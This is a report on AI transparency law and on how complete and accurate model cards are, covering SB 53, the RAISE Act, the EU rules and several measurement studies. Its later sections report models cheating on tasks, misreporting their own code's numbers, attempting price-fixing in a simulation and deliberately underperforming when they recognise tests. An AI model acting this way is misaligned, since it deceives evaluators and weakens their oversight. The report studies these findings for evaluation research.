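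SB 53 forbids developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models or how they manage those risks. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. A developer that advertised 99% recall for a bioweapons filter when its own tests had found 60% would probably break this rule. SB 53 would normally not apply to a false claim about hallucinations, such as advertising a rate of 1% when the developer's tests had found 10%.

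The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators added this exception while narrowing the text. It protects developers who make honest mistakes, which are likely when a safeguard changes soon after launch. Without it, a developer might have avoided giving any figures. The rule could still encourage vague wording, since "we apply strong protections" is harder to disprove than "99%".

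New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the same contents in transparency reports as California's law, and has the same rule on false statements and the same good-faith exception. It also doesn't mention hallucination.

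New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, whereas California requires only a description of their approach. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. Both states keep these reports from the public, along with companies' assessments of risk from using their models internally. Developers may also redact public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the nature of each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

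New York's rules may change again. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which a state senator introduced in May, would set minimum standards for frameworks. At the federal level, an executive order of December 2025 directed the Department of Justice to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could be a target.

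### Which models fall outside

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that these safety disclosures mainly cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

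A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) per token (a unit of text). A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fourteenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With the same training text, a model would need about 110 billion parameters to reach that threshold and 1.1 trillion to reach 10²⁶ operations.

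The state laws also count the computing operations used in later training. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original model and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would make the resulting model a frontier model.

Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger because better training methods can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. Outsiders also have difficulty checking how much was used, since developers often keep that figure secret. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and to consider whether outsiders could verify which models the law covers.

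The EU also exempts some free and open-source models from both the technical file and the information for downstream providers. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. Models with systemic risk don't qualify. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for exempt models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no general exemption for open models, though New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities.

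If the insurer had downloaded the 8-billion-parameter model under such a licence, the developer would not owe the insurer any information on the model's limitations, and the 14-day right to answers would not apply. The insurer could test the weights itself, which is an advantage over a closed model, but it couldn't learn from them what the developer had tested or what had failed.

### What NIST suggests

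NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024 as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, covers hallucination far more directly than any of these laws. It lists confabulation, its term for hallucination, among twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. The Profile is voluntary, and any organisation may use it, whatever the size of its model.

The profile suggests documenting how far human expertise improves a system's performance through methods such as fine-tuning, retrieval, content moderation and business rules. That would cover most of the insurer's measures. The profile also recommends checking the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during use. It recommends keeping an inventory that records known problems and the versions of underlying models. It sets no maximum acceptable confabulation rate.

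In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise the parent framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It did not call for removing references to confabulation.

| Record | Applies to | Safeguards | Factual reliability | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file | General-purpose models, except some open ones | Data filtering; alignment and adversarial tests for systemic-risk models | Evaluation results, with no test specified | Authorities, on request |
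| EU information for downstream providers | The same models | Acceptable use policy and data filtering | Limitations, in general terms | Companies building on the model |
| EU Model Report | Systemic-risk models whose developers signed the Code | Mitigations for systemic risks | Hallucination as a possible source of systemic risk | AI Office |
| EU high-risk file and instructions | High-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Human oversight, cybersecurity and risk management | Accuracy, by name | Authorities; deployers get the instructions |
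| California and New York reports | Models above 10²⁶ operations; New York from January 2027 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk work, from large developers | Not mentioned | Public |
| NIST profile | Anyone who chooses to use it | Suggested for many kinds of risk | Confabulation, by name | The organisation decides |

### Penalties and enforcement

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to document models released before the duties began. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that July's amendments expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

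California can impose civil penalties of up to $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025), though legislators had earlier considered a maximum of $10 million. In New York, the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as large, with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, and the Act gives members of the public no right to sue.

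Advertising a misleading hallucination rate can still break ordinary consumer law. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records, after alleging that its advertised severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000 was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain its metrics and how it calculated them. The settlement didn't depend on a compute threshold or a catastrophe, so the same approach could apply to a small developer or a deployer such as the insurer.

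### Does mandated disclosure inform anyone?

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that people rarely read compulsory disclosures or use them to make better decisions, yet lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure seems cheap. AI developers also complain that duties can be too vague to follow. When Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

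Writing the documentation is a modest burden for a large developer. The recommended lengths in the EU's Model Documentation Form add up to about 3,000 words, a small fraction of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Testing and legal review cost much more, especially for a small company. That is a good reason for California's shorter report and the EU's simplified form.

The main reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that the expected readers of these documents are professionals. An insurer's customer will not study a technical file, but a regulator, engineer or security researcher may, and their findings can help people who never open it. For example, Anthropic dropped the hidden form of its safeguard after specialist readers of the Fable 5 card objected.

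From California's basic report, the insurer's engineers would learn which languages a model supports, but not how often it invents an answer. Under the EU's form, an authority would receive a description of the alignment training, but the engineers would not. The critics are right that such records create work without helping the people who choose and build products. Developers that already measure hallucination and test their safeguards could add the main results in less than a page.

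## How complete are the records?

Nearly all popular open-weight models have a model card, and most large developers name some of their safeguards. Far fewer publish evidence that the safeguards work. In two surveys, researchers found nothing about hallucination for more than 60% of the models. A record counts as complete here if it contains the information a study expected, even if that information is wrong. Each study had its own list of what to expect.

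### Safeguards named and safeguards tested

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, as of 11 January 2026, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. All but two had a model card, and 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety. Safety sections often contained only a broad warning, such as "may generate harmful content", without a test method or a description of when the safeguards fail.

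Popular models were no better documented than the others. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms a model's documentation contained, which suggests that users did not favour models with thorough cards. The developer mattered much more. Meta and Google used many safety-related terms, while the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models, nearly a fifth of the sample, had few.

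Companies list safeguards much more often than they publish tests of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. It looked at each company's leading model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Eight companies listed the mitigations they had applied after the main training, and five matched these to particular risks. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results on how well the mitigations worked. No company released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat such a test.

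The average score for model mitigations was 37%. This includes a question about how companies protect model weights from theft, which eight companies answered adequately. Preventing theft doesn't make a model's answers safer, and without that question the average falls to 31% (16 of 52 possible points).

Companies did better, at 75%, on a separate group of questions about safeguards for products and deployers. These cover protections against adversarial attacks, ways of detecting machine-generated content, and guidance on responsible use. None of them requires test results.

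Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results when they released their model, while four published risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), two researchers separately scored each company on every question. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies' responses then raised their scores by 9.7 points on average. A low score can therefore mean that a company put little effort into the process. Thirty percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they received no score.

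The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but much of the fall may come from a harder test. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several others stricter. Some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

### What the records contain on hallucination

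*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) provides the most direct figure on hallucination. Its program searched the web for public information on 50 models, including model cards, technical reports and blog posts. Three language models then rated the information on each subject as detailed, superficial or absent by majority vote, and the whole process cost less than $3.

Hallucination was worth four points out of 100 for each model, and the models lost 124 points in total for missing information on it. If the total covers 50 models, that is 62% of the 200 points available. The project's website, AI Transparency Atlas, lists 48 models and describes a simpler rule, under which a model gets all four points or none. By that rule, 31 of the 48 models (65%) had nothing on hallucination. The researchers probably used the simpler rule, because the paper's totals for hallucination,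 deception (148 points) and child safety (116), each worth four points per model, are all multiples of four.

In that case, the result may understate the problem. A one-line warning could score the same four points as a full set of test results, so some models that passed may have no figures. However, the sample includes vision models, and factual hallucination may not apply to all of them.

The paper also gives inconsistent counts of its subjects, with 23 in the text and 36 in the scoring table. The weights add up to 100 only if all 36 count. The ranking of the largest gaps also depends on the weights. Sycophancy was worth two points, so 50 models could lose at most 100 points on it, and it would have ranked below hallucination even if no developer had mentioned it.

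Chae and colleagues searched the documentation of 500 models for 12 groups of terms based on NIST's list of generative AI risks. For each group, they counted the models whose documentation contained at least one of its terms. The confabulation group included "confabulate", "hallucinate", "fabricate" and related forms. It was not among the three most common groups, and the third most common, harmful bias, appeared for 183 models. So at most 183 models mentioned confabulation in these terms, and at least 317 (63%) did not.

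Counting words is a crude method, since it would miss a warning about "inaccurate output" but include a claim of "fewer hallucinations", even one without a figure. The two most common groups were information security, with 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, with 256. The word lists for both groups included "capabilities", so a card that mentioned "coding capabilities" counted towards both. This inflates both counts but doesn't affect the limit of 183, which comes from the bias group.

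The two studies' results agree in direction, but their closeness is partly luck because the studies used different models and methods. The transparency index can't settle the matter because none of its 100 questions mentions hallucination. In principle, a company could get full marks for disclosing risks without covering hallucination.

### Different scores for the same model

Two studies can give the same model very different completeness scores. The Atlas website and the transparency index both cover Grok 3, Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5, although the Atlas specifies Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

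| Model | Atlas: critical risks | Atlas: safety evaluation | Atlas: mitigations | Index: risks | Index: model mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 100% | 64% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 | 80% | 60% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 45% | 44% | 100% | 20% | 40% |

Grok 3 scores higher than Gemini 2.5 on risks in the Atlas but lower in the index. Part of the difference comes from the studies' criteria. The Atlas has a single entry for mitigations, and any relevant information seems to be enough for full marks. The first eight models on AI Transparency Atlas all have 100% for this entry. It is worth four points, the same as the model's architecture, so a developer could omit mitigations and still score 96. The index has separate criteria for listing mitigations, stating the risks they address, and providing evidence that they work.

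Timing may also have contributed, because Wan and colleagues collected most of their information in mid-2025 and xAI may have published more about Grok 3 before the Atlas appeared in December.

The Atlas may also have given credit for irrelevant material. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on six of the companies they assessed and found it better at finding information than at judging its relevance. On average, it found information that the human team had missed for 13 questions per company, and missed information that the team had found for eight. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, and the team needed expert knowledge to reject them. Three language models that vote on the same search results could all accept the same irrelevant passage. Mamirov and colleagues tested their program on several types of model but do not report comparing its verdicts with those of human readers.

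The index is the better guide to one company's safeguards because people checked each answer against detailed criteria, but the team took a year to cover 13 companies. The Atlas is more useful for finding models that may have large gaps, which someone can then check by hand.

### Scoring 97,940 bills of materials

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied machine-readable records on a far larger scale. They selected the 97,940 of Hugging Face's 2.9 million model repositories that had more than 100 downloads. They ran each one through a free tool from OWASP, the foundation behind CycloneDX. The tool reads a model's page and files, fills in a CycloneDX bill of materials and scores its completeness. About 84% of these models generate text.

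The score has five categories. In each, the tool divides the number of fields present by the number expected and multiplies the result by the category's weight. It adds up the five results and then applies any penalties:

score = *P* × Σ *wᵢ* × (fields present in category *i* ÷ fields expected in category *i*)

Here *wᵢ* is the category's weight, and *P* is 1 if there are no penalties. Two or three missing critical fields reduce the score by 10%, and four or more reduce it by 20%. Five or more missing important fields reduce it by 5%. A bill can incur both kinds of penalty.

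| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

The average final score was 54.3, so penalties took off about 2.7 points. The scores ranged only from 46.6 to 68.7.

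This score is a poor measure of how well a bill documents safeguards. A bill with an empty model card and everything else in place would get 70 points before penalties, above the average of 57. Every bill in the study also got the first 20 points, which are for fields the tool can fill in without the developer, such as the name and version of the file format.

Of the 97,940 bills, 16.7% included technical limitations and 9.8% included a safety-risk assessment. Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than placeholder text. Seven model-card fields were empty in every bill, including metrics, intended use, and ethical considerations. CycloneDX puts mitigation strategies under ethical considerations, so no bill had one in the standard field.

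The tool probably caused many of these gaps. It is hard to believe that none of the 97,940 models had a stated intended use, when Mamirov and colleagues found information on out-of-scope uses in about 60% of 100 Hugging Face cards. Some of the empty fields also have names from SPDX, the other main format, so the tool may have had no standard place for them in a CycloneDX file.

Developers name sections inconsistently, which makes their documents harder for the tool to analyze. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documents they examined, including 97 for usage information. Software that looks for a heading such as "Limitations" could easily miss the same information under "Known issues".

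Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. They compared their data for 100 bills with the tool's own score reports to check that they had recorded the scores correctly, but this couldn't reveal information the tool had missed. Finding those omissions would require filling in the fields by hand from a sample of the original cards and comparing the results with the tool's.

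The cards themselves also account for some of the missing information. Technical limitations appeared in 49% of the bills for models with both a linked research paper and a declared dataset, and in 7% of the bills for models with neither. The same tool processed both groups, so the difference probably comes from what developers wrote, or at least from how easily software could read it. Liang and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 32,111 Hugging Face cards, which Chae and colleagues cite, also found notable weaknesses in how developers described limitations and evaluation. That analysis is now dated, since users created more than 1.1 million new model repositories on the site in 2025 alone.

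If a buyer's software reads only the AI bill of materials, it makes little difference whether the developer or the tool left a field empty. But because the tool may have left some fields empty, the 9.8% can't be read as the share of developers who assess safety risks, or the 16.7% as the share who disclose limitations.

### Late and missing cards

A survey of completeness usually covers what is public on the day of the search, so it can miss delays in publication. Several prominent models in 2025 had no card at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. AI Transparency Atlas gives Grok 4 full marks for safety evaluation, but that score doesn't reflect the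 weeks when users had no card.

The index accounts for timing better because its questions about capability and risk tests require results at release. Only four of the 13 companies met this standard for risk tests, which suggests that late or missing safety results were common in 2025. The index doesn't separate companies that published late from those that never published.

Developers have a reasonable argument for waiting, since a preview may change within weeks and its card would soon be out of date. But people use previews for real work, and a short card with a date and version number would show them what the developer had tested so far. For the models it covers, California's law has since removed some of developers' freedom to wait.

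### Why developers leave things out

For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they document generative models on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Most had fine-tuned models that others had trained.

Two of the developers had little to report on hallucination because they had not measured it systematically. One, who worked on a model that handles images and text, tested it for bias with an established benchmark, which was easy to run and allowed comparisons with other models. This developer did not test for hallucination, having rarely seen companies use benchmarks for it. The other worked in a university group that looked for problems by chatting with its model. The group couldn't establish what kinds of hallucination occurred or how often, so its documentation could only warn that such models are prone to it. A vague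 sentence in a model card may therefore be an honest summary of what the developer knows.

In other cases, commercial priorities came first. A developer at a start-up that makes small, efficient models thought measuring hallucination was technically possible, but the company was concentrating on efficiency. Another asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses?" A third described competitors who published only the more lenient of two scores on a test of how well models follow instructions. Some developers also kept details of their training data private, to protect them from rivals or because the data included copyrighted material.

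Developers who did write about risks got little response. One never received feedback on the bias and limitations section. Another found that people approved of such a section but didn't think it necessary. Users of a third developer's models often skipped the documentation and asked questions on Discord, a chat service. This fits the finding that downloads are almost unrelated to how much safety information a model card contains, so a developer can't expect hallucination testing to attract more users.

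Responsibility is unclear when several companies contribute to a product. One developer saw no need to report biases that came from a public dataset, and thought someone else might be studying them. The start-up advised users in its documentation to test the model again for their own purposes. This is sensible, but the model's developer should still report the tests it has already run. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card to avoid liability for misuse.

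Specialist help can make a large difference. At the company with the image-and-text model, an ethics team tried to provoke the model into producing offensive content and helped write the section on bias and risks, the only section the developers had not written themselves. The university group had no such team, and one of its members told Tang and colleagues that people who build models "don't really know where to start" with safety testing.

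The interviews can't show how common each reason is. All 17 developers worked in the United States or the European Union and volunteered for a study about documentation, so they may care more about it than most developers do. The reasons may also differ at the largest companies, where lawyers and communications staff help decide what a card contains.

The right remedy depends on why the information is missing. A compulsory field for hallucination rates would put pressure on the start-up, which believed it could measure its rate but had other priorities. It would do little for the university group, which would first need a suitable test and people trained to run it.

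## How accurate are the records when a model is released?

A model card can have every expected field filled in and still mislead readers at release. In most documented cases, the developer reported a real result, but for a different version, set of questions or scoring method than readers assumed.

### The tested version and the released version

The best-known mismatch dates from April 2025, when Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but it came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The advertised score was accurate for the experimental version, which Meta had mentioned in its announcement. LMArena changed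 its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

In a newer case, the weights were the same but the filters affected the result. Anthropic wrote in the summary of its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on subjects that trigger its classifiers. This holds in Anthropic's own apps, where Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests. But according to the card's section on safeguards, the fallback to Opus 4.8 is off by default in the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. Unless the company turns it on, a flagged request gets no answer.

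*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter The Batch, shows how much the fallback can affect a score. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the fallback to Opus 4.8 on, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model scored 55.56% and ranked 94th, so Opus 4.8 had supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The card's summary could therefore badly mislead a company building a chemistry tutor on the API, but a company building a tool for accountants would probably not notice a difference.

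### Choosing which tests to report

Developers can also make a model look better than it is by reporting accurate results from a test that favours it. Anthropic's June card includes a test of 500 prompts that ask a model to use a tool it doesn't have, such as one for running code. The model fails if it invents the tool's output. Anthropic chose prompts on which Opus 4.6 had hallucinated, so that model was bound to do badly. Even an equally unreliable successor would probably have scored better, because it would have made some of its mistakes on other prompts. Anthropic points out this bias in the card, but someone who sees only the chart will miss it.

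Omitting test results makes it harder to compare models. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 4.5 about three scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Earlier cards had reported results for these scenarios. Anthropic left out the full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model's responses often identified the scenarios as tests, so its behaviour might not be representative. This is a good reason to distrust a reassuring score, but Anthropic could have published the results with the same warning so that readers could compare the models and judge the problem themselves.

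OpenAI is also replacing two older tests for "Critical" capabilities, its highest risk level, according to *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. Tests do go out of date, but running both the old and new tests for one release would show how much of any change in the scores comes from the new test.

### The details a score needs

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested how much the choice of prompts can change a result. They used four kinds of prompt to collect 3,200 outputs from one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and checked them for stereotypes about Christian and Muslim men and women. The highest share of outputs containing stereotyped keywords for any group was 23% when the prompts asked the model to continue a story, and 4% when they asked for a personnel memo. An auditor who flagged models with a share above 5% for any group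 would therefore flag this model using the story prompts but not the memo prompts.

Each of these rates comes from 200 outputs, and the difference between 46 stereotyped outputs and eight is too large to be due to chance. A third kind of prompt, describing a job applicant, produced 13 stereotyped outputs (6.5%). That rate would also fail the audit, but the difference between 13 and eight could easily be due to chance.

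The paper is about fairness, but hallucination rates and safeguard tests need the same details.

| Detail | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The wording, the variations and how the tester chose them | Story prompts gave almost six times the rate of memo prompts |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness the tester allowed, and how many answers per prompt | Repeating the same prompts with different random seeds gave rates from 9.4% to 12.5% |
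| Scorer | The program, model or people who judged the answers, and their instructions | Two scorers can disagree about the same answer |
| Refusals | Whether the tester counted them as failures or successes, or left them out | Fable 5 scored 93.18% or 55.56% on the same science questions |
| Base model or served system | Which filters, instructions and fallbacks were active | The API and Anthropic's apps handle a flagged request differently |

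Refusals are especially confusing because testers have good reasons to count them in opposite ways. In its tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success, since a model that refuses may still know the answer. The resulting score is a cautious upper limit on what the model can do, but it can rise just because a model refuses more often. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses ten, it scores 60%. If its successor gets the same 50 right and refuses 30, it scores 80% without having shown any new knowledge. The commentary on the GPT-6 Astra card suggests that counting refusals as successes probably caused the few large jumps in that model's results. Vals AI's stricter score counts refusals as failures because it measures what a customer receives.

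### When the judge is wrong

Developers often use one language model to grade another. For Anthropic's June card, Opus 4.7 graded about 1,000 conversations per model on how well each model followed Claude's constitution. Mythos 5 came first, or statistically tied for first, on all 15 measures. Anthropic warns that a model that reasons like its grader may score higher for that reason alone, though the company doesn't think this had a large effect.

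*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine-written documentation, shows that a language model can be a poor judge of such documentation. Two doctoral students and three language models rated unedited drafts for 100 models and datasets, along with two versions edited by another model. On a scale from one to five, both students rated the edited versions at least 0.6 points higher on average. One of the three models, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the drafts 2.95 and one of the edited versions 2.90. Its scores correlated only weakly with the students' (0.09 and 0.19). A developer who relied on this model alone could have concluded that the editing did not help.

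The other two judges agreed more closely with the students (correlations of 0.37 to 0.70). The students' scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with each other, so human ratings are an imperfect standard too.

People can also overrule a judge that is right. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes reading transcripts in which a judge had accused Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model's explanations seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected a bug in the judge, but the model had misreported numbers in its own code. Anyone checking a judge's verdicts therefore needs to look at the model's work as well as its description of that work.

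### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists test recognition among the limitations of its alignment results. The UK AI Security Institute, which evaluated Mythos 5 before release, found that every model it tested could tell the tests from real use when asked. It said it could not be confident that good results would carry over to real use.

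The effect can be large. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 reacts similarly when it recognises a test without being told, a developer's tests would understate how often it cheats in real use. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, so the exact figures may not hold for other tasks.

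A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test. The testing company Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business. The model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but then tried it. At one point it reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were part of the simulation. It might have treated real customers better. According to *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness*, Apollo, another testing organisation, found that Meta's Muse Spark called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and sometimes deliberately underperformed to avoid losing its chance of deployment.

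A card therefore needs to report how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, in which direction and by how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for leaving this out. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But the model could have chosen to be more honest, more cautious or more reckless, so readers don't know whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

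In experiments described in its June card, Anthropic suppressed Mythos 5's internal representations of being tested. If Anthropic ran the whole audit with and without this suppression and published both sets of results, readers could estimate how much those representations affect the results. The estimate would be rough, because the suppression might change other behaviour too.

Test recognition probably matters less for closed-book factual questions, because recognising a test doesn't give a model the answers. It could still change how readily the model abstains.

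### Developers' figures and outside tests

Outside testers often get different numbers from the developer. The table compares three developers' figures with outside results.

| Model and measure | Developer's figure | Outside figure | Difference in set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025), correct answers without search | Google DeepMind: 72.1% | Artificial Analysis: about 53% | SimpleQA Verified against AA-Omniscience, which has different questions |
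| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (2026), net score on AA-Omniscience | Anthropic: 57 for Mythos | Artificial Analysis: 43 for Fable | Public questions and no fallback against the full set with fallback |
| Fable 5 (2026), how often the fallback or a refusal replaces its answer | Anthropic: under 5% of sessions | Artificial Analysis: about 8% of tasks; Agents' Last Exam: about 35% | Ordinary use against benchmark tasks, many of them scientific |

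The gap for Gemini 3 Pro shows only that the second test is harder. Both figures can be correct.

Vals AI's and Anthropic's results for Fable 5's safeguards also differ largely because they measured different requests. Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, while Anthropic counted sessions on every subject. A laboratory should expect results closer to Vals AI's, and a travel agency should expect results closer to Anthropic's.

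The 14-point gap on AA-Omniscience is harder to explain. Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right, so it must have got about 24% wrong. The choice of questions probably made little difference, since models score almost the same on the public and private sets. The remaining possible causes are the fallback, the model settings and the grading. Running Mythos and Fable with the same settings and grader would show how much of the gap comes from the fallback.

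A gap between two scores is good evidence of an error only if both tests used the same version, questions, settings, scorer and treatment of refusals, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 70%, its scores on two random samples of 1,000 questions will be within about four points of each other 95% of the time. None of the three comparisons meets this standard. The Llama 4 case comes closer, because both versions were tested on the same website and the main difference was the model.

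### Corrections to published cards

Developers correct their cards, sometimes within a day. Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 8 April it removed a quotation attributed to that model but produced by Opus 4.6. It also updated the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report.

Two days after release, Anthropic rewrote the Fable 5 card's passage on the hidden safeguard and made other corrections. It had labelled Fable's results "Mythos" in three sections, which implied that the filters were off when they were on. Anthropic also corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best in the vending-machine test, from maximum effort to high effort. A company that followed the original card could have paid for extra computation and got a worse result.

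No correction in either changelog changed a hallucination rate or a safeguard test result. That could mean those figures were right, or that nobody outside Anthropic could check them well enough to find a mistake.

Both changelogs are at the front of their documents, where they are easy to find. Changes to web pages can be harder to track. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, a website for updating results that the company's system cards give only as of launch. Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (2026) points out that such pages raise questions about versions, citation and the preservation of earlier statements. If a company replaces a figure without keeping the old one, readers can't tell whether it corrected an error or ran a new test.

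### Records written by language models

Developers may be tempted to save time by having a language model write their documentation. Zhang and colleagues built the MetaGAI benchmark to test how well this works. They collected 2,541 sets of documents, each with a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. Ten language models then wrote cards from the papers alone. Three other models judged a sample of 500 of these cards, partly on faithfulness to the sources.

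On model cards, average faithfulness ranged from 3.38 to 4.50 out of five. A score of three means the sources mostly support the text, with minor extrapolation, and five means the text has no unsupported claims. Even the best system, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, therefore added some unsupported material. The study doesn't give the percentage of unsupported statements, so the scores can't be converted into a hallucination rate.

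Faithful cards could still omit many fields. GPT-5 Mini scored 4.32 for faithfulness but omitted 78% of the fields in the reference cards, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct omitted 21%. On average, the ten systems filled in more than 70% of fields in sections such as model details, but fewer than half in sections such as ethical considerations. Developers who used these systems would need to check most carefully the ethics section, where older card formats put mitigations.

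The reference cards also have weaknesses. Three small language models drafted them from all three sources, and larger models edited the drafts. When the sources contained little evidence, the small models tended to write similar placeholder text, so their agreement didn't mean the text was right. The top-scoring system had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, and a larger Qwen model was one of the judges. Both could have raised the system's score.

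Zhang and colleagues also gave the top system all three sources instead of just the paper. The quality ratings hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that the system had trouble finding and combining scattered information. But this experiment measured text quality rather than the number of missing fields, so it supports that explanation only indirectly.

They recommend treating machine-written cards as drafts for a person to check. This check matters even more for deployers. If the insurer asked a model to summarise the paper behind its downloaded model, the paper would contain nothing about the insurer's own output filter or citation checker, so a fluent draft might omit them or include a made-up description.

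### The charge of safetywashing

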